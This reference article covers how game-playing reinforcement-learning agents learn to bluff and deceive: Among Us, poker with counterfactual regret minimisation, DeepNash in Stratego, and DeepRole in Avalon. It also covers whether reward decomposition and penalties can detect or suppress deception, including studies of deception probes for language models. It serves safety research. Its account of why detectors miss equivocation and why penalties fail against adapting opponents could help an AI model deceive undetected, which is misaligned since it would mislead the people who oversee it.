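# Detecting and discouraging deception in game-playing reinforcement-learning agents with decomposed rewards

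## Hidden information, bluffing and decomposed rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, usually called an agent, by letting it act, scoring the outcome and adjusting the program so that later attempts score higher. Games suit this method because they have rules and a score. In an imperfect-information game, unlike in chess, players cannot see everything that matters, such as the other players' cards. In a social deduction game, some players hide their role or team and the others try to work it out. An agent trained on such a game with winning as its only reward may win more often when its opponents believe something false. It can then learn to bluff, conceal its role or break promises, even though nobody programmed it to.

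Researchers have tried both to detect this conduct and to discourage it. Much of their work starts from the estimates an agent uses to choose its actions, which predict how much reward each action will bring. A single estimate doesn't show why an action looks good. Reward decomposition splits it into parts, such as one for staying alive and another for finishing work, so that an observer can see which part decided the choice. It is less clear how far this helps to expose deception, and one round of a well-known party game shows both its use and its limit.

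### One round of Among Us

In Among Us, most players are Crewmates, who have small tasks to finish around a map, and a minority are Impostors, who try to kill the Crewmates without giving themselves away. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) uses a text version that keeps the original rules. Play alternates between task phases, when players act privately, and meetings, when they talk and vote. An Impostor can kill a Crewmate in the same room, and anyone who later finds the body there can report it, which starts a meeting. After a fixed number of discussion turns, each player privately votes to eject someone or abstains. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and the game announces whether that player was an Impostor. A tie ejects nobody. The Crewmates win by finishing every task or ejecting every Impostor. The Impostors win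 once there are as many of them as Crewmates.

In a round with five players, Red is the only Impostor. Red kills Blue in a room called Electrical, then walks to Storage. Green finds and reports the body. In the meeting, Pink mentions seeing Red in the corridor outside Electrical. Red can stay silent or offer an alibi, such as "I was in Storage when Blue died." The three surviving Crewmates win if they eject Red, but if they eject one of their own, two remain and Red needs only one more kill to win.

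### Policies, values and other learners

At each step an agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state. In a game like this one, the agent never sees the whole state. It gets an observation, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes as partial information about the state. For example, Pink sees Red in the corridor but not the killing. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed.

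Training aims at the return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A value function estimates this return. V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Q is the useful one for Red's problem because it estimates the return from staying silent and from giving the alibi before Red chooses between them.

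The agent learns by correcting these estimates. In Q-learning, a common method, it acts, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and moves Q(s,a) towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the reward it just got plus the discounted value of the best next action. This update has no term for whether what the agent says is true. After enough games in which the crew votes out quiet suspects, the estimated value of staying silent under suspicion drops, and Red starts talking.

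When the other players are learning too, the setting is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn at once by trial and reward in a shared environment. The best policy for each agent depends on the others' policies, which shift during training. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, notes that single-agent methods lose their guarantees under these conditions and can become unstable or fail. For example, Red's alibi works well against voters who believe alibis. If those voters learn that guilty players are the quickest to volunteer one, it works less well, and Red has to find another tactic. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve at the same pace. League training widens the set of opponents to a maintained population of past and specialised players.

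Chelărescu also classifies settings by whether the agents' interests coincide fully, conflict fully, or overlap in part. Mixed settings leave room for coalitions and betrayals, and he considers them more open to deception and less studied than the other two. Among Us has two directly opposed teams, but a Crewmate does not know who is on which team, so in practice every conversation involves mixed motives.

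### Bluffs, lies and vaguer ways to mislead

A bluff is an action that suggests a stronger or different private position than the agent has. The usual example is a large bet on a weak hand. Red also bluffs by standing at a console and pretending to work. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that others will believe it. Red's alibi is a lie, since Red was in Electrical when Blue died. Concealment is withholding relevant information, as Red would do by staying silent. Deception is intentionally causing another agent to believe something that the deceiver believes is false.

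Lying and deception overlap, but either can occur without the other. If nobody believes Red's false alibi, Red has lied but deceived no one. If Red truthfully says "I went to Storage and it was empty", and Green wrongly concludes that Red was never near the body, Red may have deceived Green without lying. A Crewmate who says something false about a room because they misremember it, and is believed, has neither lied nor deceived anyone, because the mistake was not intentional. "Intentionally" is hard to define when the deceiver is a neural network, and a formal definition of deception in terms of cause and effect has to make it precise.

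Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games of Among Us with four to eight players, all instances of the language model Llama 3.2, and searched the dialogue for falsification, concealment and equivocation, meaning vague or hedged talk that leaves the speaker room for denial. Equivocation dominated, and outright falsehoods were rare. Deceptive talk increased under social pressure but had no reliable link to winning, although Impostors won considerably more often than crews did. The study tested one older model that had not trained on the game, so it is weak evidence about agents trained on the game's reward. Still, it suggests that a detector that looks only for false sentences could miss much of the deception.

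*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for detecting deception in language models, gives each Among Us statement in its data two labels. One records whether the speaker is an Impostor or a Crewmate, and the other records whether a judging model finds a falsehood in the statement, given what the player knew. Impostor statements that contain no falsehood therefore form their own category. Crewmates lie so rarely that the researchers had to generate all 1,616 examples of Crewmate lies by having the same model replay the situation with an instruction to assert a specific falsehood. They excluded statements that mislead without asserting anything false. This makes the labels less ambiguous, but if Milkowski and Weninger's result holds more widely, it also removes much of the deception in the game from the data.

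*Lies We Can See* (2026) introduces MineAmongUs, a three-dimensional version in which agents can mislead through actions as well as speech. An earlier text-only testbed by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso shows only speech. Speech may still matter more. *Lies We Can See* cites a 2023 study of a similar game, Hoodwinked, in which stronger models deceived better mainly through more persuasive discussion and much less through different actions.

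### Deception that the rules invite

Red does nothing wrong by lying, because Among Us players know that someone will try to fool them, and the game wouldn't work if Impostors confessed. Deception is a problem when the people who set an agent's goal wanted something else, and the agent misleads someone as a shortcut to the reward. Chelărescu raises a concern of this kind in his review of agents that can give each other rewards. Researchers devised this mechanism to make self-interested agents cooperate, but he warns that an agent could use it to steer others into policies against their own interest. He mentions self-driving cars as one place where engineers might deploy such incentives.

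Deception that a game's rules invite is still worth studying for safety, mostly because the learning process can be the same as for unwanted deception. Q-learning raises the value of whatever led to reward, whether the false belief was part of the game or the result of a design flaw. Games also provide a full record of who knew what, which is scarce elsewhere. Because the log records where each player was, such as Red in Electrical, a researcher can check a detector's verdict against the facts, then rerun the round a hundred times with one detail changed. However, games can't establish how often an agent would deceive people in other settings. Skill at bluffing in poker, for example, is very weak evidence of how often an agent would mislead a customer.

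The distinction between invited and uninvited deception is also not sharp. Milkowski and Weninger stress that deception in their games arises from the players' goals, without explicit instruction. But an Impostor's goal includes avoiding detection, which is close to an instruction to deceive.

### Taking the reward apart

Suppose the designer names a set of reward types. The reward for action a in state s is then a sum over the types c:

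R(s,a) = Σ_c R_c(s,a)

Discounting and averaging act on each term separately, so the action value splits in the same way:

Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

Each R_c is a component reward, and each Q_c is the expected return from that component under the agent's policy. The agent still picks actions by the sum of the Q_c.

Reward decomposition began as a way to build agents and speed up their learning. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. A central arbitrator added up their Q-values and took the action with the highest sum. In some cases, this let each subagent use a much smaller description of the world. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) used neural networks and likewise reduced what each component had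 to represent. In one test, an agent had to collect five fruits from ten possible spots on a 10 × 10 grid. They gave each spot its own component, so each value estimate had to track only one spot, and the agent clearly outperformed a standard deep Q-network with an identical architecture. Their method also scored above human level on the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man.

Using the parts to explain an agent came later. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, credit that step to Erwig and colleagues in 2018. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compare two actions with what they call a reward difference explanation. If **Q**(s,a) stands for the whole list of component values, the explanation is the list

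Δ(s,a₁,a₂) = **Q**(s,a₁) − **Q**(s,a₂)

A positive entry is a reason for a₁ over a₂, and a negative entry is a reason against.

Red's choice can serve as a small example, with invented numbers. In it, every player earns reward for tasks (jobs done or convincingly faked), for survival, and for votes (other players voting as the speaker wants), and talking in the meeting has no effect on tasks.

| | Tasks | Survival | Votes | Total |
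|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibi | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Silence | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| Difference | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

An observer who sees only the totals learns that Red prefers the alibi by 6 points. The bottom row shows that 5 of those points come from staying in the game.

Such a row is hard to read when it has a dozen components, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. It consists of the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined, along with the disadvantages that make every advantage in the set necessary. If speaking had lowered Red's tasks component by two points, the difference would be (−2, 5, 1) for tasks, survival and votes. Survival alone outweighs the loss in tasks, so the explanation would include survival as the advantage and tasks as the disadvantage, and omit votes.

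All of this depends on the component values being right, and some learning rules get them systematically wrong. The rule that van Seijen and colleagues start from updates each component towards r_c + γ max Q_c(s′,a′), as though the agent would act from then on to maximise component c alone. Red's survival value would be calculated as if Red hid from then on, and its tasks value as if it worked steadily, though it cannot do both. Juozapaitis and colleagues ran this rule in a small grid world and found the agent directly below a treasure, pushing against a wall until the episode ended. The component values showed why the agent did this. The gold estimate included gold elsewhere on the map that the agent could still fetch if it did not end the episode by taking the treasure. To fix this, they find the next action a⁺ with the highest total value and update every component towards r_c + γQ_c(s′,a⁺).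 They proved that this converges to the correct components for the best policy when values are stored in a table, but for neural networks they offer only experiments.

Components can also reveal a motive the designer did not expect. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents that consistently landed safely in a simulated moon landing. The component values showed that, near the ground, bonuses for low speed and closeness to the pad determined nearly all of the agents' choices, although one would expect the crash penalty to matter most there. The simulator's designers had added those bonuses only to help agents learn.

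Studies have also tested whether people can read such output. Anderson and colleagues showed 124 people without AI training an agent playing a simple strategy game, and some of them also saw bars for its component values. Those who saw the bars described the agent's reasoning better on average. The agent also wrongly expected heavy penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking enemies. Only eight participants spotted this flaw, all from the groups with bars, so most people who had the evidence missed it. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) ran two further studies with an easier task, asking people which goals an agent put first. Component values helped people more than a selection of the agent's decisive moments did.

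The technique has remained common. Of the ten works in Saulières's survey that explain an action by its expected reward, eight use decomposition. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends it to actor-critic methods, in which one part of the program chooses actions and another estimates their value. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) are more reserved about its practical value, because a chart of components does not show a designer which training experiences produced an estimate or what to remove to change it.

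### When a true alibi gets the same score

Now suppose that Red is a Crewmate who passed Electrical on the way to Storage and really was there when Blue died, and that the fifth player, White, is the killer. Pink saw the same figure in the same corridor, and Green found the same body. Red has the same two options, and Green and Pink will respond to each as before because their evidence is the same. The difference between alibi and silence can again be (0, 5, 1).

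In trained agents, the two lists would probably not match exactly. Ejecting the only Impostor ends the game, unlike ejecting a Crewmate, so survival has a different value for each role. But that difference would reflect Red's role, and it would appear even if Red were an Impostor telling the truth.

So component rewards alone do not identify a lie, because they measure what an action brings the agent, not whether a statement matches what its speaker knows. A large survival entry is a reason to investigate the alibi. To call the alibi a lie, an observer has to compare it with Red's own observations, which in the first version include the killing. Calling it deception also requires finding out what Green and Pink believed before and after Red spoke.

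Researchers trying to detect deception have therefore split reward and value in several ways. Splitting by named component, as in Red's table, shows which type of reward favours an action. Splitting by counterfactual value difference subtracts the value of a stated alternative from the value of what an agent did or proposed. Splitting by causal path separates the reward an agent gets through another agent's false belief from the rest of its reward.

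## Poker and Stratego: how bluffing is learned from winning alone

Poker is the easiest game in which to trace how a reward leads a policy to bluff. The reward is a number of chips, there is no talk to interpret, and a small enough version can be solved using only fractions. Game theory also provides a standard of good play, the equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In a two-player game where one wins what the other loses, an equilibrium policy also guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. Poker's equilibria contain bluffs, so a program that learns to play poker well will bluff unless something stops it.

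### A game with one bet

The small game below is this reference's own illustration. Two players have already put 2 chips into the pot. One of them, the bettor, holds a strong or a weak hand with equal chance. The other, the caller, holds a middling hand that beats the weak one and loses to the strong one, and cannot see which of them it faces. If the bettor checks, the better hand takes the pot, so a strong hand wins 2 and a weak hand wins nothing. If the bettor bets 1 more chip, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the chip. Leaving aside what the bettor put in earlier, a bet brings it these winnings:

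| Bettor's hand | Caller folds | Caller calls |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | 3 |
| Weak | 2 | −1 |

If the bettor never bluffs, every bet comes from a strong hand. The caller then has no reason to call, and after a few hundred hands it folds to every bet. A strong hand wins only the 2 chips it would have won by checking, and the bettor averages 1 chip a hand.

If the bettor also bets every weak hand, half of its bets are bluffs. A call then gains 3 chips half the time and loses 1 the other half, so the caller always calls, and the bettor loses a chip on each bluff.

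The equilibrium lies between these extremes, where neither player can improve. Let b be the share of weak hands that the bettor bets. The bettor then bets b weak hands for every strong one, so the caller's gain from calling is proportional to 3b − 1. This is zero at b = 1/3, when one bet in four is a bluff. If the bettor bluffed more, the caller would always call, and if it bluffed less, the caller would always fold.

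The same reasoning sets how often the caller should call. If the caller calls a share c of bets, a bluff earns 2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c on average, against 0 for checking, so the two are equal at c = 2/3. If the caller called less often, the bettor would do better by bluffing with every weak hand.

At these rates a strong hand earns 2 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 = 8/3 chips and a weak hand earns 0 whether it bluffs or checks, so the bettor averages 4/3. That is a third of a chip more than a bettor that never bluffs. The whole gain comes from the strong hands, which get called more often because the bettor sometimes bluffs.

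The value of betting a strong hand therefore depends on what the bettor does with weak ones. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe this kind of dependence as the difficulty that separates imperfect-information games from chess, where the right move is the one that leads to the most valuable position.

The same arithmetic applies to Kuhn poker, a standard teaching game that Garrido-Merchán (2026) enumerates and solves in full in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. It has three cards (a jack, a queen and a king), two players who each put in 1 chip, and a single bet of 1 chip. Under equilibrium play, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. The game has many equilibria, and in each of them the first player bluffs with the jack one third as often as it bets the king, because the pot and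 the bet are the same size as above and a second player holding the queen faces the same calculation.

### How regret minimisation finds the bluff

A learning program can find these fractions without being told them. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which finds them through repeated play against itself. DeepRole, an agent for the hidden-role game Avalon, later built on CFR.

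CFR works on information sets. An information set groups all the states of the game that a player cannot tell apart, such as every deal in which it holds the same card and has seen the same betting. The player must use the same policy in all of them. For each information set I and each action a, the program keeps a running total of regret, meaning how much more the player would have earned by always taking a there:

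R(I,a) = Σ_t p_t(I) × [u_t(I,a) − u_t(I)]

Here u_t(I) is the player's expected winnings from I under the policies of round t, and u_t(I,a) is the expected winnings if the player always takes action a at I. The weight p_t(I) is the probability that the cards and the other player's choices lead to I. It excludes the probability of the player's own choices leading there, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual". As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, this lets the program keep learning about situations that its current policy rarely enters.

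In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses at random.

A few rounds of the one-bet game show a bluff emerging. Both players start by tossing a coin at every decision. With the caller calling half of all bets, a bluff earns half a chip on average and checking earns 0, so tossing a coin between them averages a quarter of a chip. The regret is +0.25 for bluffing and −0.25 for checking. (The weight is the same for both actions in every round, so it can be ignored.) In round two, the bettor bluffs with every weak hand. Calling also did well in round one, so the caller now calls every bet and each bluff loses a chip. The regret for checking rises by 1 to 0.75 while the regret for bluffing stays at 0.25, so in round three the bettor bluffs a quarter of the time.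 Bluffs still lose, and by round four the bettor has stopped bluffing.

Then the caller loses when it calls, because every bet it calls comes from a strong hand. Its regret for not folding grows, and in round seven it starts to fold. Bluffing becomes profitable again, and by round ten the bettor bluffs with 57% of its weak hands.

The two policies keep changing in response to each other, but their averages over all rounds converge. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's overall regret is never larger than the sum of its positive regrets at the separate information sets, and that the average regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. Once both players' average regret is below a small ε, their average policies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. The one-bet game has only one equilibrium, so the average bluff rate must approach 1/3 and the average call rate 2/3. When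 Garrido-Merchán runs the same rule in rock-paper-scissors, the latest policies cycle, but the average policy after 20,000 rounds plays the three moves with probabilities 0.334, 0.329 and 0.337.

A later variant, CFR+, resets negative regrets to zero after each round. In the example, the regret for bluffing fell to −3.5 before the caller began to fold, and the bettor could not bluff again until that regret had risen back above zero. With CFR+, the bettor would have resumed bluffing as soon as bluffs became profitable.

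Like the Q-learning update, this procedure has no term for honesty. The bluff appears because both players are comparing chips.

Zinkevich and colleagues applied the method to two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has just under 10¹⁸ states. They sorted similar card sequences into ten groups per betting round, which cut the game to about 1.65 × 10¹² states, and ran 2 billion iterations in under 14 days on four processors. Exploitability, a standard measure of such a policy, is its average loss to the strongest possible opponent. Their policy could lose at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, while a player that always folds loses 750 thousandths. This bound holds only in the simplified game, and an opponent that exploits differences between hands in the same group could do better.

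Agents can also learn to bluff without regret tables. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) compares CFR with a deep Q-network, which does Q-learning with a neural network, in a simplified poker game. Both agents bluffed, and although the Q-network did so less often, its bluffs succeeded more often, so the two performed about equally well overall. The study identified bluffs by applying thresholds and statistical rules to game logs, and its counts depend on those rules.

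In the one-bet game, a Q-learning agent cannot determine how often to bluff from its Q-values, even if they are perfectly accurate, because bluffing and checking a weak hand are both worth exactly 0 at equilibrium. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) finds a related problem in language models, which can give a plausible reason for playing one hand a certain way and still miss the frequencies that balance the whole range of hands. Self-play also does not always reach equilibrium. In *BluffJAX* (2026), a neural version of CFR came close to equilibrium in Kuhn poker but struggled in the larger Leduc game, and two algorithms failed to break even in the game Bluff, where players must judge when an opponent is lying.

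### DeepNash and Stratego

CFR stores a regret for every action in every information set, which rules it out for very large games such as Stratego. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board and tries to capture the other's Flag. Most pieces have a rank, and when two meet, both players see them and the lower one leaves the board. The Marshal, ranked 10, is the highest, but the Spy can capture it by attacking first. Scouts, ranked 2, can cross several squares at once. There are about 10⁶⁶ ways to set up one side, compared with about 10³ possible pairs of cards in hold'em. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that compressed tables had let CFR handle games with about 10¹⁴ information sets, more than a hundred orders of magnitude fewer than Stratego has.

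DeepMind's Stratego agent, DeepNash, replaces the table with a neural network. It is model-free, meaning that it does not explicitly try to model the opponent's hidden pieces (DeepMind, 2022). It also does not search through future moves during play. It learned by self-play from the results of games.

Ordinary self-play would tend to cycle, as the bettor and caller did. DeepNash uses a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics to pull the current policy itself towards equilibrium, so that it need not keep an average. Each cycle has three steps. The first changes the reward by comparing each player's policy π with a fixed reference policy π_ref:

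r′ = r − η log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] + η log[π_opp(a_opp)/π_ref,opp(a_opp)]

The agent pays a charge when it takes an action that it now favours more than the reference policy does, and it gains when its opponent does the same. The constant η sets the strength of this pull. In the second step, the agent learns in the modified game. In the idealised form, the probability of each action changes at a rate

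dπ(a)/dτ = π(a) × [Q(a) − Σ_x π(x)Q(x)]

so actions that do better than the policy's average become more common. The modified reward guarantees that this process comes to rest at a single point. That point is not yet an equilibrium of the real game, so the third step makes it the new reference policy and the cycle starts again.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if they match and the other if they differ. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. With η = 0.2 and an initial reference policy of 99.9% heads, the first cycle ends with one player at 89.6% heads and the other at 26.3%. Further cycles move both towards one half. In small games of this kind, the sequence provably converges to equilibrium, where the policy and its reference coincide and the added terms vanish. For a game as large as Stratego, the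 evidence for convergence is empirical.

The network's input includes the agent's own pieces and what the opponent could have deduced about them from the moves so far. For example, a piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb or the Flag. These possible deductions matter especially for bluffing, because the network can learn from them which types each piece could still pass for.

In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked matches against people on the Gravon games site and won 42, which put it third in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs.

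Perolat and colleagues describe three bluffs from the Gravon matches, including a positive and a negative bluff. In a positive bluff, a player acts as though a piece were stronger than it is. DeepNash used an unrevealed Scout to chase an opponent's 8, as the 10 would. The opponent brought its Spy over to capture the supposed 10, and lost the Spy to the Scout. In a negative bluff, a player acts as though a piece were weaker than it is. DeepNash moved its hidden 10 like a weaker piece, perhaps the Spy, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.

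The third bluff was more complicated. DeepNash moved a hidden Scout up to the opponent's 10, as if the Scout were a Spy. A few moves later, this allowed DeepNash's 7 to capture the opponent's 5 before the 5 could take the Scout and reveal what it was.

These examples were selected, and the paper doesn't report how often bluffing occurs. It says it uses words such as "deception" because a human observer would naturally describe the play that way. All three examples are bluffs, but it is harder to tell whether they also count as deception, because the network contains no explicit estimate of the opponent's beliefs and no goal of making them false.

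"Winning alone" also needs a small qualification for DeepNash, which learned to bluff through self-play but used several hand-written rules that its developers added for matches. One rule is based on the assumption that certain strong pieces would never pass up a safe capture, so it excludes those identities for any piece that does. Perolat and colleagues observed that the rule helped mostly by tracking what the human knew about DeepNash's own pieces, which avoided some inconsistent bluffs. For example, a piece that has declined to capture an exposed 9 is unlikely to fool many people if it later poses as the 10.

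### Stronger players since DeepNash

Sokota and colleagues have since overtaken DeepNash with a program called Ataraxos. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, in a 20-game series with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer could study its play between games over three weeks, but the program could not adapt to him. Ataraxos trained on about 160 million games for less than $8,000. DeepNash used 5.5 billion games, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that its training cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

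Sokota and colleagues also point out that most strong players had left Gravon by 2022, and that those who remained did not know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it, including Niemeijer. Sokota and colleagues have an obvious interest in the comparison, and DeepMind told them that a direct match was impossible because the code no longer runs. Still, given the championship results, "human expert" describes DeepNash's level more fairly than its third place does.

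Ataraxos also learned by self-play from game outcomes. Unlike DeepNash, it has a separate network that estimates the opponent's hidden pieces, and before each move it samples possible boards from that network and simulates play from them. Players who faced it found its pieces hard to guess. They said it used some bluffs less than humans do and others that humans consider too risky to try. These are impressions rather than counts, but they fit the theory. An equilibrium sets how often each bluff should occur, and humans may habitually use some bluffs too often and others too rarely.

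The program's designers had to keep its play random enough during training. When they reduced the pressure towards random play too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then became too predictable to learn further and was often easy to exploit. Predictability is also a weakness in the one-bet game, where a bettor that always does the same thing with a weak hand loses to a caller that notices.

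Sokota and colleagues also trained a version for Barrage Stratego, which uses 8 pieces a side and, they say, demands more bluffing. It won all four of its 50-game series against three leading players. The closest was against Niemeijer, which it won 26–21 with 3 draws. After the designers added search, it beat Niemeijer 31–14 with 5 draws.

Outside board games, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained only on wins and losses in a strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These results measure the agent's strength, not its bluffing, but they make it less likely that Stratego was a special case in which a win-or-lose reward was enough.

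### Charging the bettor for bluffs

The obvious way to get an honest bettor is to penalize deception. Researchers have tried such penalties in experiments on signalling agents and language models. The one-bet game is simple enough to work out in advance what a penalty should do. This is again the reference's own illustration, not a published result.

Suppose the designer subtracts L chips from the bettor's reward each time it bets a weak hand. The calculation assumes that the penalty applies to every bluff and nothing else, and that the caller keeps learning, is not penalized, and still plays for chips.

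The bettor's condition for being indifferent between bluffing and checking becomes

2(1 − c) − c − L = 0, so c = (2 − L)/3

The caller still gains 3 chips by calling a bluff and loses 1 by calling a strong hand, so the bluff rate that leaves it indifferent is still 1/3. For any L below 2, the penalty changes how often the caller calls at equilibrium but not how often the bettor bluffs.

With a penalty of L = 1, the bettor at first bluffs less. Most bets then come from strong hands, so the caller loses by calling and folds more often. This makes bluffing more profitable, and the bettor starts bluffing more again. Play settles when the caller calls only 1/3 of bets, because a bluff then earns 1 chip on average, which exactly offsets the penalty. The bettor ends up bluffing as often as it did without the penalty, and its bluffs succeed twice as often.

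Its winnings do not fall either. It now earns 7/3 chips on a strong hand. It bluffs on a third of its weak hands and earns 1 chip each time, which averages 1/3 of a chip over all weak hands. Strong and weak hands are equally common, so it still wins 4/3 chips a hand on average. Only the penalised return drops, to 7/6, because one hand in six is a bluff and each bluff carries a one-chip penalty.

When L is above 2, a bluff loses even if the caller always folds, because it can win at most 2 chips. The bettor stops bluffing, the caller folds to every bet, and the bettor's winnings fall to 1 chip a hand. When L is exactly 2, any bluff rate up to 1/3 is an equilibrium.

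| | Share of weak hands that bluff | Share of bets called | Chips per hand | Return after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| L = 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 7/6 |
| L above 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L = 1, caller frozen | 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

In the last row, the caller stops learning and keeps calling 2/3 of bets. A bluff then earns 0 before the penalty, so any positive penalty makes bluffing a losing move and ends it. The caller still calls bets made with strong hands, so the bettor loses nothing by giving up bluffing.

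As Garrido-Merchán points out, an agent can treat others as part of its environment only while their policies are frozen. A designer who forgot this could be badly misled here, because in a test against the frozen caller, a tiny penalty would eliminate bluffing without reducing the agent's winnings. Once the caller resumed learning, it would start to fold, and the agent would bluff again.

To stop an agent from bluffing against a frozen caller that calls with probability c, the penalty has to exceed 2 − 3c chips, which is half a chip if the caller calls half the time. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) notes that equilibrium play is safe but gives up extra winnings against opponents who are not at equilibrium. An agent that learns to collect those winnings will bluff more against people who fold too much, and will need a larger penalty to stop.

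The threshold of 2 is the size of the pot. With a pot of P and a bet of B, the bluff rate that keeps the caller indifferent is B/(P + B). This rate does not depend on the penalty L, and bluffing stops only when L exceeds P, the amount a successful bluff wins. If a detector catches only half of the bluffs, the penalty for each one it catches must be more than twice the pot to stop bluffing.

Real games have several bet sizes, several rounds and imperfect detectors, and agents may not reach equilibrium, so these fractions will not apply exactly. The need to let opponents re-learn before evaluating a penalty should still apply.

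### No separate reward for the bluff

Detection runs into a related difficulty. A bluff's reward arrives as ordinary chips, with no component of its own. A designer could still split the chips by how the bettor won them, as in the reward decompositions for Red's alibi, with one component for pots that it wins when the caller folds and another for hands that end in a call. In the one-bet game without a penalty, the expected values are:

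| Action | From folds | From calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet a weak hand | 2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Check a weak hand | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet a strong hand | 2/3 | 2 | 8/3 |

A bluff earns chips when the opponent folds, but the folds column has the same 2/3 for an honest bet. The calls column differs between the two only because it reflects which hand is weaker, which an observer who can see the cards already knows. The totals don't help either, since bluffing and checking a weak hand are worth the same. The profit from bluffing appears in the value of the strong hand, which is 8/3 chips instead of the 2 it would earn if the bettor never bluffed.

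An observer could measure the profit from bluffing by comparing two whole policies, one from training the bettor with bluffs and one from training it without. If the caller adapts to each policy, the bettor earns 4/3 of a chip per hand with bluffs and 1 chip without, a difference of 1/3. If the caller's strategy is held fixed, the difference is 0.

DeepNash offers even less to inspect, because its value function outputs one number for the whole position. In one Gravon match, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, but its value function still estimated its chance of winning at around 70%. Most of its remaining pieces had never moved, while many of its opponent's strongest pieces had been revealed. Perolat and colleagues attribute the high estimate to this information advantage, which is plausible, but they had to infer it from the board because the network has no separate output for what the opponent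 does not know.

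## Avalon, Hidden Agenda and Werewolf: training against many opponents

Unlike DeepNash, the Avalon agent DeepRole keeps an explicit, human-readable estimate of what an observer should believe. In *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) built it by extending the CFR methods that had worked in poker with neural networks that estimate which side will win and a step that deduces hidden roles.

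Five-player Avalon has three Resistance members and two Spies, who know each other. One Resistance member, Merlin, knows every role. In each round, players take turns proposing a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes on it in public. Once a majority approves a team, its members secretly choose success or failure. Resistance members must choose success, Spies may choose either, and the mission fails if anyone chooses failure. The players learn how many chose failure but not who. The Spies win after three failed missions or five rejected proposals in a row. The Resistance wins after three successful missions, unless one of the Spies, the Assassin, then correctly guesses who Merlin is.

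Both sides therefore have something to hide. A Spy can let a mission succeed to look loyal, and Merlin has to help the Resistance without appearing to know too much.

### Sixty ways to deal the roles

There are 60 ways to deal these roles to five players. DeepRole keeps a probability for each of them and updates it with Bayes' rule:

b(ρ|h) ∝ b(ρ) × C(h,ρ) × Π_i π_i(h,ρ)

Here ρ is one way of dealing the roles, h is the public history of the game, and b(ρ) starts at 1/60. Under the current policy, π_i(h,ρ) is the probability that player i would have acted as it did if ρ were true. C(h,ρ) is 1 if ρ is logically consistent with h and 0 if not.

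The formula needs C because the product treats each player separately. Suppose players 1 and 2 go on a mission and it fails. At least one of them must have chosen failure, but Resistance members would both have chosen success. The product alone would not rule out the deals in which both are Resistance members. C removes those deals, which leaves 42 of the 60. This elimination alone raises the probability that player 1 is a Spy from 40% to 57%.

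A successful mission is harder to interpret, because Spies can choose success too. Let q be the probability that a Spy on the team does so. Of the ten possible pairs of Spies, three leave both Spies off the team, six put one Spy on it and one puts both on it. If the observer ignores votes and proposals, the probability that player 1 is a Spy is

(3q + q²)/(3 + 6q + q²)

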